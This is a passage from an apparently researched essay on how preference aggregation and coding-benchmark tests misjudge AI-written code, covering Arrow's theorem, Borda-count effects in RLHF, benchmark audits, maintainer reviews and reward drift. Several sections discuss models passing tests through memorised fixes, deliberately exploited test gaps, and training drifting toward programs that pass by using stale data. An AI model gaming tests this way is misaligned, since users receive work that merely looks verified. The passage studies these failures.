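The hospital could instead ask for scores from 0 to 10 and take a weighted average. *Requirements Negotiation Using Multi-Criteria Preference* adds numerical analysis of preferences to the WinWin steps to help stakeholders choose among options. An average always gives a ranking, but that ranking depends on the weights.

| | Log | Reason | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's score | 10 | 6 | 0 |
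| Privacy officer's score | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Lawyer's score | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average, equal weights | 4.67 | **5.33** | 5.00 |
| Average, doctor 50%, others 25% each | **6.00** | 5.50 | 3.75 |
| Average, privacy officer 40%, others 30% each | 4.60 | 4.80 | **5.50** |

Each design wins under one of these sets of weights, even though nobody's ratings have changed. The weights in a grading rubric can have the same effect. Averaging also treats the doctor's 10 as equal to the lawyer's 10, and it gives people a reason to exaggerate. With equal weights, the privacy officer gets Reason, her last choice. If she reports a 7 for Log instead of her true rating of 4, its average rises to 5.67 and she gets her second choice.

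### What Arrow's theorem does and does not rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these difficulties don't come from a poor choice of formula. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The group ranking contains no cycles.
- If everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
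- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on what they think of a third option.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting violates the first condition, as the hospital's three votes showed. Letting the emergency doctor decide everything meets the first three conditions but violates the last.

Some groups can avoid the problem the theorem describes. If the hospital's designs lay along one line from most open to most private, and each person liked designs less the further they were from a favourite point, majority voting among an odd number of people would produce no cycle. The theorem also doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that a compromise can't be found. It covers only rules that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to the weighted average, which uses how strongly people feel, but somebody has to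 decide how to compare one person's feelings with another's.

Stakeholders who can bargain avoid part of the problem because they can change the options. The privacy officer might accept Log if the hospital pays someone to review every emergency access the next morning and write a short justification. The doctor would still have fast access, and the lawyer would get the written justification. If all three people prefer this package to the three original designs, they don't need a rule for ranking those designs.

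Bargaining only partly solves this problem. If three departments decide by majority how to share a fixed budget, any two can gain by cutting out the third, so the cycles return. WinWin avoids this by requiring everyone's consent, but that gives each participant a veto, and people who aren't in the negotiation, such as the patients, get no say. Bargaining also requires somebody to have money, time or another feature to offer. A verifier that averages fixed scores can record the result of a bargain, but it can't generate proposals.

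### Learning a score from pooled preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also combines many people's preferences into one score, often without anybody choosing a rule for doing so. The model that predicts people's preferences, called the reward model, learns from their pooled choices between pairs of answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard version of this method ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. For an answer a from a set of answers A,

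BC(a) = (1/|A|) × Σ p(a, b), summed over every answer b in A

where p(a, b) is the share of people who choose a over b. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A colour gets one point each time a person ranks another colour below it, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins although three of the five people put blue first. If we remove green, which is nobody's favourite, blue beats red by three to two, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's third condition.

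Training a reward model on pooled comparisons can also work against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from high-income families, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, with a value of −1 to each, and has a value of +10 to each of the other 20%. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. They also proved that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much somebody cares. But when differences between people amount to similar random noise on every answer, the reward model's ranking, which follows the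 Borda count, matches the ranking by average value.

One of their experiments used a public dataset in which raters had followed conflicting instructions. Some had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. These goals clash when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

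| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious about disagreement | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of scores for each answer and uses the low end to judge the answer. It nearly halved the rate of harmful choices with a small loss of helpfulness, without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Keeping the disagreement in the data was more useful here than averaging it out.

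Later papers have qualified the Borda result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow the majority if only one person labels each comparison, so it would pick blue in the colour example. The paper also cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, for general preferences, a cycle somewhere in the data becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

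*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on the damage. The best possible average utility, divided by the average utility of the Borda winner, is at most

((β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β))²

where β measures how reliably people choose the option they like better. The limit is about 1.17 for β = 1 and 6.4 for β = 5. It gets worse as people become more reliable, because occasional "wrong" choices are what reveal that somebody hardly cares between two options.

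A developer can change the rule for combining stakeholders' preferences but cannot avoid using one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implies some way of making collective decisions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for rules that give nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Its main example is a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences.

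### Grading against one manager's decision

Some verifiers avoid combining preferences by always using one person's choice. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer, released in 2025, draws on more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth over $1 million in total. Automated tests grade the coding tasks, but the "manager" tasks ask a model to choose among freelancers' proposals for the same job. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the benchmark grades these choices against the original managers' choices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.9% in early 2025.

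*SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 manager tasks. Each has a bug report or feature request and at least two proposals, each of which restates the problem, explains its cause and suggests a solution. The model picks one proposal and gets credit only if it matches the human choice. Given the number of proposals per task, random guessing would score at most about 27%.

| Model | Matched the manager |
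|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5 with access to the code | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on managers' choices | 53.2% |

A high score means that a model predicts what these managers chose, but several of the other proposals may also have been workable. Because each task has only one decision, the benchmark also can't measure how often a second manager would have chosen differently. Maintainers do sometimes disagree about the same patch.

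However, maintainers have reasons for these choices. Tan and colleagues read 339 public discussions in which a maintainer had picked a proposal, and classified the main reason. The most common was risk and safety (43%), followed by how thoroughly the proposal fixed the problem (29%) and ease of maintenance (16%). In 86 cases the maintainer wanted a small change that was unlikely to break anything, and in 68 wanted to remove the root cause even if a smaller patch would have hidden the symptom. These aims often conflict, and maintainers chose between them based on the circumstances of each case. The sample probably makes maintainers look more consistent than they are, because it includes only discussions in which the maintainer gave a clear reason.

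Tan and colleagues then trained the small model with supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, 40% of the reward depended on matching the maintainer's choice. The other 60% depended on similarity to reference texts, including an explanation and an improved plan. GPT-5 had helped write these texts from the maintainers' reasons. The gain from 34.7% to 53.2% shows that a model can learn something general from individual decisions.

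Predicting managers and writing useful plans were different skills. The trained model matched the managers more often than GPT-5 did, but its plans were no more useful for coding. Another model solved 110 of 198 coding tasks with plans from either model, and 96 without a plan. A reward for agreeing with a manager therefore needs a separate check on whether the result is good.

### Conflicts that somebody settles before coding starts

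Much of this may matter less in practice than in theory, because organisations rarely rely on a test suite to settle such disputes. A hospital has a board, a privacy law and a budget, and one of these will usually settle how emergency access works before a programmer starts. Once the hospital has chosen Log, a test that requires the record to open is a fair test of that decision, even if the lawyer still dislikes it. In 273 of the 339 discussions that Tan and colleagues read, people compared, clarified or revised the proposals before settling on a direction. Boehm and Egyed also found that most win conditions caused no dispute. Together, these findings suggest that conflict spoils a smaller share of coding tasks than the voting examples might suggest.

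The board can settle only the conflicts that somebody has noticed. If nobody thinks of the unconscious patient at night, the programmer or the model decides without knowing it. The model also needs to be told what was decided. Maintainers often settle the direction in a long discussion, and if a training task includes the original request but omits the discussion, the model has to guess the outcome. If it guesses the other reasonable answer, the result is a false reject.

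Organisations also settle the same dispute differently. If one hospital chooses Log and another chooses Colleague, a model trained on tasks from both will get opposite rewards for the same program. If each task states the hospital's rule, the model can learn to follow it. Otherwise the model will learn whichever rule is more common in the training data, and apply that rule even in hospitals that decided against it.

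## How often coding tests disagree with what was wanted

Most of the evidence on false rejects and false accepts comes from public benchmarks, because researchers can count these errors only if they can inspect the tasks, tests and patches. Companies rarely publish the tasks they train on, but many of those tasks come from public repositories and are prepared in much the same way as benchmark tasks.

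The two kinds of error partly cancel in a benchmark score. If, out of 100 patches, the tests fail ten good ones and pass ten bad ones, the pass rate is right even though 20 patches have the wrong score. In training, each attempt gets its own reward, so the errors don't cancel.

### Good patches that fail

SWE-bench Verified is the 500-task version of SWE-bench that professional developers vetted for OpenAI in 2024. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that this review removed more than two thirds of the tasks.

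SWE-bench Verified still contained flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

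| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the implementation that the issue doesn't state | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functions that the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

An example of the first flaw comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted pyreverse, the part of pylint that draws diagrams of a program, to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If a patch draws correct diagrams but calls its helper something else, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks of this kind from the original benchmark, and three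 developers had then reviewed this one, but it got past all of them.

The second flaw appears in a task from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for values of x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, zero is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function didn't return it. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other reported problems, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three fixes, but the model receives only the report about the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed what the report described and then failed the tests for the other two.

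The sympy tests reflect what the maintainers wanted, which was all three fixes. The fault is in the text the model receives. In the pylint task, the text is fine, but the tests require a name that no pyreverse user would see.

### From 138 tasks to all 500

The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 kept failing them, and one reason a good model fails is that the test rejects correct work, so flawed tasks are overrepresented in the sample. If none of the other 362 tasks is flawed, the rate for the benchmark is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. If they are flawed as often as the audited ones, it is 59.4%, or about 297 tasks. The higher figure is implausible because o3 solved the other 362 consistently, so their tests accept at least some solutions.

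Some of those 362 probably have flaws too. o3 can pass a strict test by guessing or remembering a name the test requires. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the developer's fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the audit had classed as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning refers to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. An audit that starts from failures is also likely to miss tests that are too easy. The 16.4% is therefore closer to a minimum than to an average.

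Brand and Denain, who work with the research organisation Epoch AI, had given a lower estimate of 5% to 10% eight months earlier. They found 85 tasks that none of the benchmark's five best submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for the tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved, the figure rises to 10%.

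OpenAI's minimum is above the top of that range, even though Brand and Denain tried to be strict. They counted one task as invalid because the issue mentions only negative hours, while the tests also check negative minutes. Many programmers would have checked the minutes without being told, so a reviewer has to decide how much a developer should infer. OpenAI's engineers may have judged this differently. They also inspected more than three times as many tasks, with more reviewers for each.

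If the audit is right, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so a gain of more than 2.7 points would have required passing flawed tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Both estimates cover only the tasks that remained after developers had discarded most of the original set. Tasks that a pipeline generates from issues for a few cents each get no such review, so their error rate is probably higher. The remaining issues are also unusually clear and small. According to Brand and Denain, engineers could fix about 90% of them in under an hour.

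### Passing tasks that are broken

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The benchmark's 731 public tasks come from the history of feature changes in repositories. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, which began with an automatic filter that read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which often resolves apparent ambiguities in the instructions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

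The audit sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- The tests enforce details of the implementation that the instructions don't specify.
- The instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- The instructions are misleading, or contradict the tests.

Weak tests cause false accepts, while the other three flaws mostly cause false rejects. The reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers called them the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review did so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so both totals may be too low.

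OpenAI traces the flaws to the source of the tasks, which is pull requests. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and not to judge every possible solution.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About 30% of the tasks are broken, which leaves about 70% that are sound, so some of the passes at 80.3% must be on broken tasks.

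| | Agents' review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes on broken tasks, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks with weak tests as the main flaw | 30 | 69 |
| Passes on tasks with some other main flaw, at least | 26 | 36 |

These are minimums, because they assume that the model passed every sound task and every task with weak tests.

Weak tests are the simplest explanation, but as the last row shows, they can't account for all the passes. A test that rejects many correct solutions still accepts some, and a model that knows a project's naming habits may guess one that passes. The model may also remember the original fix. OpenAI found some cases of this, but less evidence than for Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. A model can also exploit a gap in the tests on purpose. The reviewers may also have called a task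 broken when a careful reader could have worked out what was required. The published figures don't separate these explanations, so a higher score on this benchmark could come from better programming, better memory or better guesses about the tests.

### Bad patches that pass

A direct way to look for false accepts is to write more tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o generate extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, at an average cost of $1.60 per task. They ran these on the developer's fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

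One case comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make its curve-fitting function handle missing data. Given four points with x = 1, 2, missing, 4 and y = 2, 4, 6, 8, the function should leave out the third point and fit a curve to the others. A patch written by an IBM agent removed missing values from x and y separately, which leaves three x values and four y values and causes an error. The patch passed because the original test only used data in which x and y were missing at the same points.

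Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks (5.2%). Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. They also found faults in the program that reads the test results. It sometimes mistook a comment line for a test name, and 271 tasks had errors of this kind in their lists of required tests. Correcting the lists exposed 79 wrong patches. Some patches were in both groups, so the total was 169 wrong patches.

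The effect on scores was small. The leading agent at the time fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with the agent that had been second. But the method can only find certain errors. It needs at least one passing patch to compare with the developer's fix, so it covered about 82% of the Verified tasks. It also treats that fix as correct, so it would not flag an unreadable patch that behaves the same way. The new tests were also only as good as GPT-4o could make them in 2024.

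### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a broader comparison. It paid four active maintainers to review AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (2025).

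METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that these projects had already merged, all of which pass the automated tests. It did not tell the maintainers which patches were which. They accepted only about 68% of the human patches and rejected roughly 15.

METR treats this 68% as the highest merge rate any author could expect and divides each model's merge rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, and the unadjusted rate was 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after adjustment.

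Whether the adjustment is right depends on why the maintainers rejected the human patches. If they were inconsistent or in a bad mood, the same noise affects their reviews of the AI patches, and METR is right to remove it. If the projects now have stricter standards, the old patches fall short of what the maintainers want today, and the adjustment removes some real disagreement between the tests and the maintainers. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over small problems.

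The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs ("core functionality"), and others broke unrelated code. The rest had poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions, or had no recorded reason. Better tests of behaviour could have caught only the first two kinds of failure. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them with Claude Opus 4 and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

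The gap also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without the automatic checks they normally see, and may have recognised some of the human patches. They were also told to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed it.

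The study also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of the issues (3.7%). This is lower than OpenAI's 16.4%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject correct work. Those tests produce a false reject only when someone submits a correct patch of the kind they reject, and many failing patches are simply wrong. METR's sample was also small and not random.

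An earlier pilot, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 patches reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

The 24-point gap is much larger than the one or two points that Yu and colleagues took off the leading agents' scores. Yu and colleagues asked whether a patch behaves like the developer's fix, while the maintainers also asked whether they would want to maintain the code. Most of the disagreement in METR's study may therefore come from requirements that the tests never covered, though differences in the models and in reviewers' strictness also contribute.

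### When reviewers' demands become tests

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from maintainers' requests that can be tested. In one example, a contributor to Pydantic, a library that checks data in Python programs, added a way to leave certain extra fields out when saving data. It worked, but it changed a public format that other people's programs relied on. A reviewer objected and proposed adding an optional parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out, and a second can check that programs written for the old format still run. The contributor's first version would pass the first test and fail the second.

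He and colleagues took demands like this from real reviews and moved each one into another project where it made sense. An AI agent planted a bug there and wrote two sets of tests, one to check the repair and one to check the reviewer's demand. It also wrote two repairs, and kept the task only if the tests gave the following results.

| State of the project | Functional tests | Constraint tests |
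|---|---|---|
| With the bug | Fail | – |
| Repaired, ignoring the constraint | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired, respecting the constraint | Pass | Pass |

The third line shows that the constraint can be met, and the second shows that a working repair doesn't automatically meet it. After further checks by models and people, 303 tasks from 75 Python projects remained. About half of the constraints concern errors. For example, one requires the error message to name the unsupported data type.

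Four models attempted every task twice, once with the constraint in their instructions and once without.

| Model | Repairs that passed the functional tests, constraint stated | Of these, respected it | Share that respected it when unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 70.5% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 64.4% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 64.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 46.4% | 20.8% |

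With the constraint stated, the models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke the constraint. The published rates imply that about 346 of 706 passing repairs (49%) broke it when it was not stated.

In this experiment, GPT-5.5 respected the constraint in more than half of its working repairs even when nobody had stated it, partly because it already knew conventions that people leave unsaid and perhaps partly by luck. Stating the constraint reduced the share of repairs that violated it from 45.4% to 29.5%, so leaving it out explains about a third of the violations. The rest occurred even when the instructions included it. The model did worst on constraints that required it to look beyond the reported failure, for instance by applying the same fix to similar cases or releasing a resource when a program ends.

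When the constraint was stated, the share of tasks with a working repair fell slightly for GPT-5.5, from 75.6% to 74.9%, and by 3.3 to 9.9 percentage points for the other models. He and colleagues suggest that an extra requirement may steer a model away from a simpler repair that works. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair breaks the constraint, so the 34.3% is also not an estimate for ordinary pull requests, many of which contain changes no reviewer would object to. The experiment does show that a model that has information about a requirement can fix the bug and still break the requirement, and that the violation won't show up in a functional score.

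### Review comments that never became tests

He and colleagues could use only some of the comments they collected. They filtered out requests about documentation, formatting, naming, spelling and the way people work together, along with anything too vague to verify. They put the counts for each stage in a supplement. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) published full counts for a comparable project, *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, which turned human review comments into tests to evaluate AI code reviewers.

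| Stage | Comments left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on 671 pull requests | 1,313 | – |
| A model judged the comment specific and verifiable | 595 | 718 |
| A model wrote a test that fails before the change and passes after it | 481 | 114 |
| A coding agent, guided by the comment, passed the test | 234 | 247 |

Only 17.8% of the comments passed every stage. This understates the share of reviewers' demands that a program can check, because the 718 comments removed at the first stage include questions, thanks and praise, which aren't demands. They also include real concerns that a test can't reliably confirm, and the paper doesn't separate the two groups. Of the 595 comments that a model judged verifiable, 81% became a working test and 39% passed every stage.

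The last stage removed more than half of the remaining tests. The agent saw the reviewer's comment but not the test, and had a fixed number of attempts. Some changes may have been too difficult for it. In other cases the test probably required something that wasn't in the comment, as in the pylint task.

Of the 234 remaining tests, only 42 run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect its source text or outward form. In one pull request, a reviewer worried that a database field limited to 200 characters would run out of space, and suggested the TextField type instead. The test checks for the word "TextField" in the code. It rightly rejects a patch that only raises the limit to 400, but it would also reject a patch that removed the limit another way, even though the reviewer's worry was about space. Two of the researchers compared 50 of the tests with the original comments and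 reported 84% agreement. In the other cases, the test covered only part of the comment or fitted one implementation too closely.

Zhang and colleagues then used the tests to score four AI review tools. Together, the tools raised the points needed to pass 97 of the 234 tests (41.5%). But people who read 92 of the tools' comments judged 77 (84%) of them useful. The tools had mostly found things to improve that the tests didn't cover. A verifier built from one reviewer's comments doesn't reward good points that the reviewer didn't make.

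### How one company filters its training tasks

A company can look for these faults before it trains a model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection did this for a model with openly available weights. Reflection gathered several million tasks that programs could score, across coding, mathematics and other fields, and kept nearly one million. It aimed for "zero noise" in the rewards, so that a model earns a reward if and only if it has actually solved the task.

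For coding tasks, Reflection first checked that the tests failed before the developer's change and passed after it. The pylint and sympy tasks would both pass that check, so Reflection ran several more.

1. Models compared the text of each task with its tests. They looked for instructions that depend on a missing attachment or discussion, and for tests that reject equivalent solutions. If the text could be repaired, it was rewritten and checked again.
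2. Models then reviewed the task without seeing the developer's solution. They asked whether a reader could work out every tested requirement from the text and the code, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or incomplete solution could pass. Reflection put each question to a model three times, and a single "no" was enough to reject the task.
3. An "ambiguity judge", an agent that could run code, looked for false rejects. Where practical, it wrote a different solution that fits the instructions and ran the tests to see whether they rejected it.
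4. A "verifier-strength judge" looked for false accepts. It listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, and then tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass.

The ambiguity judge could write a patch for the pylint task with a differently named helper and see that it fails. For the seaborn task, the verifier-strength judge could list "x missing, y present" as a case and find that no test covers it.

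The second step is deliberately strict. Suppose each of the nine answers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good task. A good task then survives all nine with probability 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so the step discards more than a third of the good tasks. A company with millions of candidate tasks may prefer that to training on bad ones. Reflection also kept checking tasks during training. When every attempt at a task failed, it used models to investigate whether the task was hard or the tests were wrong.

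Rates from public benchmarks therefore can't be applied to a carefully filtered training set, which should have fewer errors of both kinds. It's uncertain how many fewer, because the judges are models too and will miss some faults. The reduction from several million tasks to one million doesn't measure how many were ambiguous, because Reflection also removed tasks that were too easy, too hard or too similar to others.

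When a task's text leaves out something that people wanted, Reflection either adds it or discards the task. This is sensible when the tests are fixed and the model has nobody to ask, since the reward would otherwise depend on a lucky guess. But much engineering work starts from a request like the doctor's "quickly", where the developer has to notice that something is missing and find out what it is. Because the filter is designed to complete or remove such requests, a model trained on the resulting tasks gets plenty of practice in meeting requirements that are already clear, and very little in recognising when they aren't.

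Filtering also checks the tests only against the instructions and the code, and what people want may not appear in either. If neither shows that a patient's summary has to be current, both judges could approve the tests, and the server that answers from last night's copy would still earn the full reward.

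## What training does with an incomplete score

Even careful filtering leaves some tasks with a wrong score. The harm depends on how many there are and on whether the same kind of bad work passes every time.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Let p be the share of a model's attempts that really meet the requirement. Suppose the verifier passes a bad attempt with probability a (a false accept) and fails a good one with probability b (a false reject), whatever the attempt looks like. Good attempts make up a share p and pass with probability 1 − b. Bad attempts make up the other 1 − p and pass with probability a. The average reward is therefore

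p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a + b is below 1, a model that does better work still earns a higher average reward. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, raising p from 30% to 60% raises the average reward from 0.31 to 0.52. With a perfect verifier, it would rise from 0.30 to 0.60. The errors shrink the difference to 70% of its true size, so a developer needs roughly twice as many attempts to detect it (1/0.7² ≈ 2). If a + b is exactly 1, the average reward is the same regardless of quality, and if it is above 1, worse work earns a higher average reward.

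Timing tests can cause errors of this kind, because a busy machine may slow down any program. The errors waste computing time, but they don't reinforce any particular bad habit, since a mistake that passes by luck will usually fail the next time.

A missing requirement is different, because the server that answers from last night's copy passes the half-second test on every run. Suppose a model writes three kinds of program for the ward. "Live" programs read the current record, as the nurses want, but take longer than half a second in 20% of test runs. "Copy" programs answer from last night's copy and always pass. "Broken" programs always fail. At first, 10 of every 80 bad programs are copies, so a is 12.5% and b is 20%, and the formula predicts that training will help. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that after each round developers train the model to write each kind of program in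 proportion to its share of the programs that passed.

| Round | Live | Copy | Broken | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 26% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0% | 88% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% | 0% | 90% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 0% | 96% |

The first round eliminates the broken programs and triples the share of live ones. After that, the pass rate keeps rising while the share of good programs falls to about 2% by round 20. The formula's prediction fails because *a* doesn't stay constant. Once every bad program is a copy, every bad program passes, so *a* is 1.

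An omission doesn't always cause this drift. If the live programs also passed every time, they would score the same as the copies and keep their two-to-one lead. Training drifts towards the copies because they pass more reliably. This difference in reliability is probably common, since meeting an extra requirement usually takes more work and adds another chance to fail.

### Effort moves to what the score covers

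In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in pay, where a worker divides their effort between several tasks and only some of the results can be measured. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their result to AI. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Similarly, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. Sometimes it is best to weaken the reward for the measurable task or remove it.

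The comparison with models is imperfect. A fixed salary works because most teachers do some unmeasured work anyway. The nearest equivalent in a model is whatever good behaviour it had before reinforcement learning, which developers can protect by training for less time or by penalising drift from the starting model.

A small example shows both the benefit and the harm. Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide between making code work (f) and making it easy to maintain (m), so f + m ≤ 1. People value both, with diminishing returns:

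V = √f + √m

The tests measure only f.

| Stage | f | m | Test score | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Unused effort has gone into function | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.38 |
| Some effort has moved from maintainability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.26 |
| All effort goes into function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The early gain is real because the model starts with 0.4 units of unused effort, which training puts into function without taking any from maintainability. Beyond f = 0.7, function can improve only at the expense of maintainability, which by then is worth more at the margin. The best split is half and half, with a value of 1.41.

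The true value falls below its starting level only after f passes 0.99, so a developer who trains for somewhat too long is still better off than before training. But the test score rises at every stage, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

A more capable model may also make up for neglecting maintainability. If it had two units of effort and spent both on function, the value would be √2, or about 1.41, the same as the best split of one unit gives. This works only because the formula lets extra function compensate for poor maintainability, and some failures can't be offset that way. For example, a hospital system that shows the wrong patient's allergies is unacceptable however fast it is.

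### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an omitted goal leads to unlimited losses. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the score covers only J of them (J < L). The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible level.

Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly to get a better score. This is why m ends at zero in the example above.

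That may or may not be a disaster. The second theorem says that the true value eventually falls below any level u, however low, under these conditions:

- The score is fixed, continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute that it covers.
- The optimiser eventually reaches the best possible score, or raises it without limit if there is no best.
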